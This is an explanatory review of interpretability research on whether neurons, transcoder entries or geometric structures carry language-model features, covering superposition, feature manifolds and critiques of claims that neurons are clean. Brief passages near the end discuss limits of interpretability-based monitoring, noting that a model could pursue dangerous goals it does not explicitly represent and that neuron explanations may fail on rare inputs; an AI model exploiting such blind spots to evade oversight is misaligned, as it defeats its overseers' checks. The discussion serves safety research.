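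In top-k transcoders, the two types of entry also differed in how far they had moved from their random starting points. Neuron features had turned almost completely away from their starting directions, whereas the encoders of other entries still had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting values. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active entries had turned far from their starting directions, including those that matched no neuron.

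A transcoder's starting point can also align its entries with neurons. When the encoder started at neuron directions, 92% of the entries ended with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% after an ordinary start. Such a transcoder isn't evidence that the network's own features align with neurons. The neuron features in ordinary transcoders are better evidence, because training moved them there from random directions.

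### What the neurons miss

Transcoders reconstruct the block's output better than a small selection of neurons does. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the error was larger than if they had always predicted the average output. After they added a trained linear map to the output, the reconstruction was still worse than a transcoder's, but the model's next-token predictions stayed closer to the original, as measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution lies from another). They infer that part of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour. The comparison gives the neurons an advantage, however, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence and gave the transcoders no such correction.

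Transcoders were also better at finding specific phrases. The researchers took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health", and for each pair chose the single neuron and the single transcoder entry in the first six layers that best distinguished text containing the pair from text containing only one of the words. In Gemma 3 4B, the chosen transcoder entry had its strongest activation on text containing the pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0.0% for the chosen neuron. A unit can separate a phrase from the comparison texts and still respond more strongly to something else.

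The 75.6% comes from one transcoder. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B scored 21.7% and 2.6% on the same test, although both recognised the phrases about equally well when used as probes. Probes with eight neurons in Gemma 3 4B also recognised the phrases, with AUCs of about 0.98 to 0.99, as we would expect from a code that uses a few neurons together. On the broader set of 113 probing tasks, single neurons did at least as well on average as single transcoder entries.

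Neurons also become harder to interpret outside their strongest activations. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was given ten text excerpts for each of two units and had to decide which unit an eleventh excerpt came from. When the excerpts came only from the strongest activations, it did about equally well on neurons and transcoder entries. When they came from the whole range, it did noticeably worse on neurons. Dictionary entries can have the same problem to some degree. According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), many sparse autoencoder features are interpretable only at high activation strengths.

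The translation of a single word shows how a transcoder can help. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and none of them means simply "red". One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". Shabalin and Piotrowski found top-k transcoder entries whose strongest activations were all on "red". They could approximate the writing direction of one such entry as

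0.68 × (red and transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + 0.15 and 0.09 × two further neurons.

This combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the entry, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. If the network uses that direction, its code for "red" is non-local but concentrated in very few neurons. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoder had no such entry. It contained only neuron features for the same three neurons, and the first of these mixed "red" and "transparent", as its neuron did.

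### Artefacts or badly learned features?

If the entries that match no neuron are artefacts, a transcoder for a late layer is largely an indirect way of selecting neurons. Researchers could skip the training and build their circuits from neurons directly. A circuit that ran through the unmatched entries would describe steps the network doesn't take, even if every entry had a convincing label. Larger dictionaries wouldn't help, because they would mostly add more arbitrary entries. But the mixed meanings of neurons at weaker activations would still need an explanation, so the artefact view would not show that every feature is local.

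If the entries are real features that training recovers badly, a list of neurons alone would leave out features that transcoders are supposed to find, such as one for a rare phrase or one for red alone. Researchers would have reason to improve the training rather than abandon it. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, pooled entries from several runs, kept those that recurred most often and trained briefly from there. The resulting dictionaries were more stable and reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. Until such methods are reliable, an entry from a single run is at best a hypothesis about what the network represents.

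Shabalin and Piotrowski showed that training can miss units known to exist. They trained new MLP blocks to imitate the output of a block from Gemma 3 4B, whose 10,240 neurons were known. A new block of the same size reproduced only 72.6% of the neurons closely enough to count as matches. A block with an eighth as many neurons reproduced 0.9%, yet still explained about 85% of the variance. A feature's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

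The balance between the two explanations may also differ from layer to layer. Neuron features are much less common in the early layers of most of the Gemma models, where the phrase test gave transcoders their largest advantage. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran their main seed tests on one layer of one model, and they measured local derivatives only for JumpReLU transcoders. Their main results come from base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and mostly from English text. These models are all dense, meaning they use every neuron for every token, whereas most of the strongest open-weight models are mixtures of experts.

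Their preliminary results for mixtures of experts don't clearly favour either explanation. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, single neurons passed the phrase test in 20.1% of cases, far more often than in the dense models. But a transcoder for a layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had matching entries for only 25.6% of the layer's neurons.

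## Could the carrier be neither a neuron nor a single direction?

The transcoder entries that match no neuron may be pieces of features that have no single direction, rather than artefacts or badly learned directions. A feature might need two dimensions or lie along a curve, and each entry in a dictionary of single directions could then capture only part of it.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a layer represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, 51.4 degrees apart. Each day then has two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle:

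| Day | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. The second is different for every day, but it puts the days out of order, running from highest to lowest as Wednesday, Tuesday, Thursday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Saturday. No other weighted sum of the two coordinates puts the days in order either, because any such sum rises along one half of the circle and falls along the other. With both coordinates, moving on by a day is always the same rotation of 51.4 degrees. On a line numbered from 1 to 7, the same step would mean adding 1 for six of the days and subtracting 6 for Sunday.

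A single direction can still pick out one day. Wednesday's direction gives 1 for Wednesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates it. A dictionary whose entries are single directions would therefore probably contain seven entries, one per day. Four entries, for the two ends of each axis, could also rebuild every point, but most days would then need two active entries with a total strength of up to 1.41, instead of one with a strength of 1. Someone reading the seven entries would find seven clear features but would have to compare their directions to learn that they form a cycle.

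In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such groups. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. A location feature, for example, could be reducible because it could split into latitude and longitude. They grouped autoencoder entries with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. They found few other examples that they could interpret, and were unsure why.

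To test whether models use these circles, researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

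A feature's number of dimensions also doesn't determine how many neurons carry it. A layer could spread the cosine and sine over thousands of neurons or, if activations can be negative, store each in its own neuron.

### A circle or seven points?

If the weekday circle were continuous, a point between two days should represent a time such as late Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this, since "very early" and "very late" shifted a day's activation towards its neighbours. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the test with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size.

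They then moved the activation halfway towards the next day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large change along a time-of-day direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved activations towards the centre of the circle, but the activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days rather than filling the gap between them.

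Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states that lie on a circle. If so, a dictionary with one entry per day misses only their circular arrangement. But there are only seven weekdays, so we might expect separate states here even if models represent other quantities continuously.

### A curve for counting characters

Claude 3.5 Haiku can predict where a line should break in text wrapped to a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that the average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and that capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, even though the vectors do not lie along a single direction. This is a real case of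 the problem with the temperature stored as (t, t²), where a probe can read a curve along a straight line.

A curve lets the model keep neighbouring counts apart without making the activations very large. Suppose neighbouring counts must be at least 1 unit apart to be told apart despite noise. On a straight line, the first and last of 150 counts would be 74.5 units from the middle. On a circle, every count could be about 24 units from the centre, and a curve that also bends through other dimensions can be even more compact.

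The model also has to compare the count with the width of earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width and the match is closest just before the line is full. If each quantity were a single number, the head could only multiply the two, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking near the end of the line.

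Their dictionary contained ten entries for the character count, each active over a range, such as about 35 to 55 characters or about 45 to 65. Together they rebuilt the curve well, with slight kinks. When the researchers replaced only the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and found messier results than ten entries for one curve. The autoencoders used many overlapping entries for a curve, whereas ideally a small fixed group would span the dimensions the curve occupies. Among the entries for calendar years, some responded to a particular final digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

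Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves could explain why retrained dictionaries disagree, since two runs can divide the same curve at different places. This is plausible for years or temperatures, but less so for an entry like the one for abbreviated country names in court citations. They reassembled some curves, including those for temperature and colour, by grouping entries that were active together or excluded each other. When they grouped entries by similar directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, it worked poorly. Bhalla and colleagues describe such grouping as "a workaround, not a solution".

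### Addition with 28 neurons

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. A model that represents months on a circle might instead be expected to add them by rotating around it.

To find where the addition happens, the researchers trained subspaces of the residual stream with 8 or 16 dimensions. The aim was that copying the part of an activation inside a subspace from one prompt to another would change the answer as if one quantity in the question had changed. Just before the MLP block of layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add with more than 95% success. Just after the block, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but swapping the result almost always worked.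 The block must therefore combine the starting month with the number of months to add.

Copying the model's result from a months question into an addition problem showed that the result is an ordinary sum. For "twenty months after October", for instance, the copied result could be 30 (20 + 10). With the result copied in, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The model often had the right sum even when it named the wrong month.

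The researchers then looked for the neurons that write this sum. For each neuron in the block, they measured how much of its writing vector lay inside the subspace for the result of an addition problem, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A random vector would score about 0.06, but 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, scored above 0.4. Switching off these 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%.

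The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10 responds in much the same way to sums that differ by 10, as if it tracked the last digit. Each group writes to a circle of its own, on which a sum n has the angle 360° × n/T, where T is the period. Some of these angles show how the model can tell 14 from 2, although both correspond to February:

| Period | Angle for 2 | Angle for 14 |
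|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 288° |
| 10 | 72° | 144° |
| 20 | 36° | 252° |
| 12 (a circle of months) | 60° | 60° |

Within a group, each neuron shifts the activation along a fixed direction by an amount that depends on its own activation, and these shifts add up to the correct angle. The group with period 2 has two neurons, one for odd sums and one for sums of two even numbers. Without these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, such as the month before or after the correct one.

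The model also uses these neurons for weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues repeated the search for each task and found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, all but one of which were among the 28. One neuron with period 10 responds similarly to seven months after June, seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00. It does the same arithmetic each time, though someone who saw only these inputs might call it polysemantic.

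The mechanism is therefore geometric, but a researcher can still find most of it in a few neurons. Its code is strictly non-local, since each sum involves several neurons, but it is far from spanning the whole layer. A one-direction dictionary would probably divide each circle into separate entries, such as one for sums ending in 4 and another for sums ending in 5. Shabalin and Piotrowski's arithmetic test on the same model gives some independent support for a role for single neurons, since most of its addition entries aligned well with neurons.

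The number 28 depends on the threshold of 0.4. With only these neurons left on, most of the new errors came from adding two large numbers, so the search probably missed some neurons with long periods. The 28 neurons perform only the addition, and the study doesn't explain how later layers turn 14 into February. A model can also store months on a circle without using that circle to add them. Feucht and colleagues found the familiar circle of months at the word for the month, but at the end of the question a circle for the answer appeared reliably only from layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

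### Regions instead of directions

Thresholds are also a problem for treating directions as the carriers, because scaling a layer's input can change the direction of its output. Take two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + y − 2). The input (1, 0.5) gives (1, 0), but doubling it to (2, 1) gives (2, 1), because the second neuron is now active. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) reports this effect in an image classifier. Scaling up the classifier's activations for a picture of a cougar made it classify the animal as a cheetah.

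One proposal is to use regions of activation space, called polytopes, as the unit of analysis instead. Each polytope contains all the activation vectors that turn the same later neurons on and off. Within a polytope, a ReLU network performs a single linear calculation plus a constant. A feature would then be a group of neighbouring polytopes that the network treats similarly. In a dictionary that gives each feature one direction, scaling up the activations for a picture of a cougar would only strengthen the cougar entry. It would not show that the network now treats the picture differently.

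Black and colleagues tested three predictions. They expected small regions to have a single meaning, and most clusters of activations did, even when the clustering used only whether each neuron was on or off. But many directions also kept one meaning across regions, so this result is only weak evidence for regions over directions. They also expected more boundaries between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network. Finally, they expected boundaries to be dense where scaling an activation changes the predicted class, but many changes occurred where boundaries were sparse.

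The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Black and colleagues had no way to break a region down into features that can be understood separately. They were not sure the gains outweighed the drawbacks. The problem with scaling activations is also less severe in a transformer, because the rescaling before each block cancels any doubling of the whole residual stream vector.

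Interactions between features, like thresholds, could produce nonlinear structure. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposed that networks encode these interactions as well as the features themselves, and trained an extra component to predict what a sparse autoencoder had missed in OpenLLaMA-3B. The component reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, but 95.5% of the correction came from its linear part, so most of what the autoencoder had missed may still have been ordinary sums of features.

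### Does a network's work break down into features?

A network can represent features as circles, curves or regions. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, raises the possibility that much of a network's work doesn't involve representing features at all. The author accepts that many features have directions, but questions the stronger claim that nearly all of them do and that people can understand each one in isolation, which would mean that a long enough list of features would describe the whole network.

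The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a system must at some point behave correctly without an explicit representation of the rule it follows. A chess player may picture the board, but must still choose a move from that picture. If applying a rule always required looking up another rule, the player would never move. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, and the reason may not be stored anywhere in the program.

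Other variables may be explicit but have no meaning outside the calculation, such as a counter of how often a program has repeated a step. Reading the texts that activate such a variable would reveal little. A larger dictionary can also explain less than a smaller one. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but a large dictionary might learn nine, one for each coloured shape. If these arguments are right, checking every entry in a dictionary for dangerous goals can't guarantee that a model has none, because the model could pursue a goal it doesn't explicitly represent.

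The best reply in the discussion below the essay argues that directions are useful to networks both for combining parts and for making decisions. Parts that combine freely are easier to handle if each has its own subspace, and a simple boundary between two decisions has one direction perpendicular to it. The essay treats the question as empirical, and its main reason for believing in directions is that researchers keep finding them. The reply explains why there should be many such features, but doesn't show that a list of them would be complete.

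An incomplete or clumsy list of features can still lead researchers to the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues noticed dictionary entries for ranges of character counts before they suspected a curve. They describe the extra pieces as a "complexity tax" on the explanation rather than a mistake. How Llama adds numbers supports part of each position. Researchers can read and change the sum in the activations, so the sum is a feature in the ordinary sense. But the rule for adding is in the weights of the neurons, and a list of features would leave it out.

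## Was the original evidence of tangled neurons misread?

A neuron that responds both to seven months after June and to seventeen hours after 16:00 looks polysemantic until someone works out which sum it helps to calculate. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misjudged neurons in much the same way from the beginning. He included the examples, some of them his own, that first convinced researchers that neurons were hopelessly mixed. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, wrote *Zoom In*, a 2020 article on the neurons of an image classifier, with Chris Olah and others. He also started OpenAI's project to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL.

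### The cat-and-car neuron and the hidden car

Both famous examples come from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier on which researchers developed many of their methods. They could interpret plenty of neurons in its early layers but almost none in the last one. The estimate for that layer at the time was about 5%, according to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay.

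Neuron 55 in layer 4e responded strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. No ordinary concept seemed to cover both, so the neuron became the standard example of polysemanticity, but on its own it was weak evidence of superposition.

The second example seemed to be stronger evidence. In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a circuit in which a car feature spread into a set of neurons that otherwise appeared to detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature among neurons where it would do little harm, and that later neurons could recover it from the combination of those neurons.

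For example, suppose there are four dog neurons. Each dog activates one of them with strength 2, and its breed determines which one. A car activates all four with strength 1. The activations add up to 2 for a dog and 4 for a car, so a later neuron that computes ReLU(sum − 3) outputs 0 for the dog and 1 for the car. If two dogs of different breeds appear in one picture, their activations also add up to 4 and would look like a car, but this matters little if such pictures are rare.

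The scheme is useless unless some later neuron computes that sum, and Cammarata now says that nothing in InceptionV1 uses it. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second. If he is right, the field lost its most direct evidence of superposition in this network. His claim is hard to prove, though, because several later neurons could each use a small part of the sum.

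### What the neurons might detect instead

Researchers had interpreted these neurons partly through feature visualisation, which starts from an arbitrary image and changes its pixels step by step to raise a neuron's activation. According to Leiphone, this could mislead them because InceptionV1's training images include so many cats and dogs that the procedure tends to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron responds to something else. Cammarata's team therefore kept the synthetic images closer to real ones in how they activate the network. They also looked for images that minimise a neuron's activation.

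On this evidence, neuron 55 detects V shapes. It responds to the pointed faces of foxes, flames, the fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of water from fireboats, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its value. The ReLU keeps the response to wheels from reaching later layers, but that response still helps show what the neuron's weights measure.

Calling the neuron a V detector does more than rename "cat or car", because a V detector should respond to flames and a cat-or-car detector shouldn't. A V detector should also respond to most other V shapes and ignore cats in poses that don't form one. These predictions need testing, since the butterfly unit in AlexNet failed to respond to many monarchs.

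On the new reading, the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. Leiphone reports that the team traced gradients through the circuit and cut connections to see what changed. A car seen from the front activates these neurons, and the signal later divides between separate circuits for recognising cars and dogs.

Later car neurons may therefore still take input from the "dog" neurons, as they would under superposition. But that input would indicate only that something faces the camera, and other inputs would have to identify it as a car. One could test this by checking whether any weighted sum of the "dog" neurons separates cars from other symmetrical objects facing the camera, and whether later neurons use that sum.

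### Retraining the messy layers

The last layer of InceptionV1 was a larger problem than either example, because almost every neuron in it looked like an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made them look worse. He retrained the model with design changes that developers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. The retrained model had the same number of parameters and the same training data, and he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

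The improved network was no larger, which is a good argument that a shortage of neurons didn't cause the tangling. But it doesn't show what happens when neurons are scarce. InceptionV1 sorts images into 1,000 classes and has 1,024 neurons in its last layer, so a well-trained version could come close to giving each class its own neuron. A language model has to deal with far more than 1,000 subjects.

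Cammarata also trained versions that differed 300-fold in size and found all of them broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Leiphone describes another experiment in which Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to round shapes.

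The ten-neuron experiment is a weaker test of superposition than it seems. In the toy model by Elhage and colleagues, neurons each represented a single feature when features were common, even if there were too few neurons for all the features. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so we wouldn't expect neurons in that layer to mix features. The small versions of the whole network are more informative because particular kinds of car are rare enough for superposition to be useful. The neurons in these small networks reportedly responded to broader categories without mixing unrelated things.

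Results from AlexNet fit less well. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with the principal components of its activations and finds that explanations based on neurons are less complete and harder to understand. This suggests that better tools alone won't make neurons the best units in every network, though it doesn't contradict the claim about modern designs, since AlexNet is older than InceptionV1.

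### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to several things. He explains most of these cases by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new meanings during training, each growing out of an earlier one. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary, since "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", but "diy" connects the two because it contains "iy" and stands for "do it yourself".

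The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Things that share a neuron | rarely occur together, and need not be related | are linked by a chain of small steps |
| New meanings during training | can appear anywhere | appear next to an existing meaning |
| Effect of having fewer neurons | more unrelated things per neuron | broader concepts |
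| Later neurons | recover separate features from combinations | have no hidden feature to recover |

One of Cammarata's examples supports his side of the first row. A language-model neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with him, which often appear in the same texts as Trump, whereas the features that shared space in the toy model were mostly ones that rarely occurred together. The example would be stronger evidence if we knew that the model had to distinguish the hats from Trump, because features that it never has to distinguish can merge without superposition.

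A chain of related concepts is also easy to find after the fact. Leiphone describes a neuron whose responses spread from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. If every concept has 20 related ones, three steps can lead to up to 8,000 concepts and four steps to 160,000. We could probably link most random pairs of concepts this way, so a plausible chain is weak evidence on its own.

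The order in which a neuron's responses appear during training is better evidence. If the neuron had responded to "do it yourself" before "diy", the explanation would fail for that neuron. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow during training and has seen the pattern everywhere he looked. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and found that they were starting to respond to features close to those they already responded to. A stricter test would be to predict, from an early stage of training, which feature a neuron will respond to next, and then check whether it does.

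Even if every chain is real, someone who sees the neuron active would have to look at other neurons to know whether the text contains "iy" or "do it yourself". Recursive generalization can therefore explain why a neuron is polysemantic, but it doesn't make the neuron a reliable detector for any one of its meanings.

There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that neurons are in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition throughout a network would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. She expects superposition in the residual stream instead, where the need for compression is greater. She also cites VPD, a method that breaks a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.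 That count is reliable only if the method is, and we have seen dictionary training miss units that certainly existed.

### The estimates for Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles (neurons split by sign) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are "not yet understood". He reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and models with up to trillions of parameters. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

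The jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much networks have changed, because the model, the tools, the standard for success and the unit being counted are all different. A neuron that does one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative counts as two clean poles here, but would count as polysemantic if researchers judged the whole neuron. Counting poles separately is reasonable, but it raises the score.

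Cammarata warns that the share depends on how weak the activations included are, on the neuron's depth in the network and on "what you view as 'one thing'". One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. It also seemed to have unrelated functions until the researchers noticed that it was often active where the next word would be "boat". Their tool had missed this because it analyzed only the text before each activation. In a few small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons showed no arbitrary mixtures at strong activations.

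He included an overall score because early reviewers felt lost without one, but he advises against treating it as precise. The 90% is best read as an experienced researcher's estimate, and someone else could reach a different number from the same activations without making a mistake.

### Reading a neuron by what it writes

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of the Anthropic Fellows Program studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron with activation a adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of weights. In *Part 2* (2026), they compare a neuron to a steering vector that the context switches on and off.

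To find out what w means, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement behind it: nudge the residual stream slightly at one layer, record how the final layer's vector moves, and average the result over many texts and positions. This gives a matrix J for each layer. Multiplying by U, the table of weights that converts the final vector into a score for every token, gives the neuron's approximate effect on the scores:

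change in token scores ≈ a · U J w.

Suppose U J w is −0.4 for the token "John" and the neuron's activation is −5. The neuron then raises the score of "John" by about 2, which multiplies its odds relative to an unaffected token by e², or about 7.

Shone and Dunlap show a neuron of this kind in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one simple function when judged by what it writes, but its activations combine computer security with the New Testament, and an existing automated description of them doesn't mention John.

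A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron that contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would not count toward that figure, so the finding is compatible with some polysemantic neurons whose meaning depends on the context.

The J-lens can hide effects that vary between texts, because J is an average. For example, if a neuron's output raises a token's score in half of all texts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average is zero. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also report that some positions in a text give very noisy results that corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each and combines these with learned weights. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Some neurons that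 look meaningless through the J-lens may therefore be readable with a better tool, and a neuron may look simple only because averaging hides some of its effects.

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether representations change from layer to layer, which would force researchers to learn a new code for each layer. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This makes sense if later blocks mostly add to the residual stream without rewriting what is already there. The result makes neurons from different layers easier to compare, but it doesn't show how many neurons carry a feature.

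They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Suppose 20 neurons each add 0.5 to the score of the right answer, which leads the next-best answer by 6. Switching off 12 of them only produces a tie, so it takes 13 to change the answer. Every neuron could have a clear meaning even though no single one would be necessary for the right answer.

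Even on this account, no single neuron carries the fact, so its code is distributed by the definition used since the 1980s. It resembles Thorpe's semi-local code more than his highly distributed one, because each neuron still has a plain meaning. If Shone and Dunlap are right, reading a fact is easier, but removing it still requires finding many neurons.

### Who decides what counts as one concept?

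We can count a neuron's meanings by the inputs that activate it, by its training history or by its output. The "iy" neuron has several meanings if we count by inputs, but a single branching one if we count by training history. The John neuron has at least two by inputs and one by output. None of these standards is wrong, so a high count under one doesn't refute a low count under another.

Counting a neuron's functions by its output nearly guarantees a count of one. An MLP neuron always writes the same vector, apart from sign and size, so one could say that every neuron has a single function by definition. Shone and Dunlap avoid this by checking whether the vector contributes unrelated concepts, but then someone has to decide which concepts are related. A judge who accepts "things named John" as one concept might also accept "things shaped like a V", while a stricter judge might accept neither.

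In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the label "polysemantic" can depend on this choice. They therefore describe neurons mainly by their role in circuits, but still find some that are genuinely polysemantic.

The choice of concept can also move a non-local code without removing it. If neuron 55 detects V shapes, the code for V shapes is local, but the network still has to recognise cats from a combination of Vs, fur, whiskers and other clues. The same happened with "red" in Thorpe's local code. Learning about the V detector may satisfy someone who wants to understand the network, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the network has detected a cat.

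We can limit the judge's freedom by requiring that a description written from one set of texts predict which new texts will activate the neuron. A vague description such as "various technical and religious terms" would do badly on this test. Cammarata's claims about individual neurons can be tested this way, even if the idea of "one main job" can't be.

### Are strong activations a fair sample?

Most neurons look less tangled at their strongest activations, so whether the original evidence was misread depends on whether the weak activations matter. Suppose a neuron is active on 10,000 tokens, with an average activation of 8 on 100 of them and 0.5 on the other 9,900. The strong activations add up to 800 and the weak ones to 4,950, so by this measure most of the neuron's output comes from weak activations.

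But when the token scores change slightly, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions grows roughly with the square of the change. The squares add up to 6,400 for the strong activations and 2,475 for the weak ones, which reverses the result. This comparison assumes that the effects of different neurons don't reinforce one another. If thousands of weakly active neurons shift the scores in the same direction, their combined effect can be large.

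Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the highest and lowest 3% of their activations, which supports the focus on strong activations. Cammarata argues that researchers should set the range for each neuron separately instead of applying one percentile to all. This may suit the neurons better, but it gives the rater another choice to make. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's matching test, neurons did worse than transcoder entries only when weaker activations were included, which is consistent with Cammarata's warning that the threshold affects the score.

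### Familiar texts and unfamiliar ones

The choice of texts can make neurons look cleaner too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire publications, points out that researchers most want interpretability for behaviour they didn't expect. If a situation occurs in one of a million documents, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including it. A neat description of a neuron could therefore hold for the whole sample but fail in that situation.

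The reply proposes testing explanations on nonsense made of random words, rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and puzzles with newly invented rules that the model would have to learn from the prompt. In each case, an explanation based on neurons should tell us more about the model's behaviour than we could learn by reading the prompt. Describing a neuron as "active on French text" would fail this test on an ordinary French prompt, even if the description were accurate.

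This objection means that a score from ordinary text shouldn't reassure anyone who wants to monitor a model for rare and dangerous behaviour. It doesn't show that neurons are less readable on unusual texts, and dictionary entries and probes can also fail on unfamiliar data.

### What outsiders have found so far

Several researchers doubted that the essay changed much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

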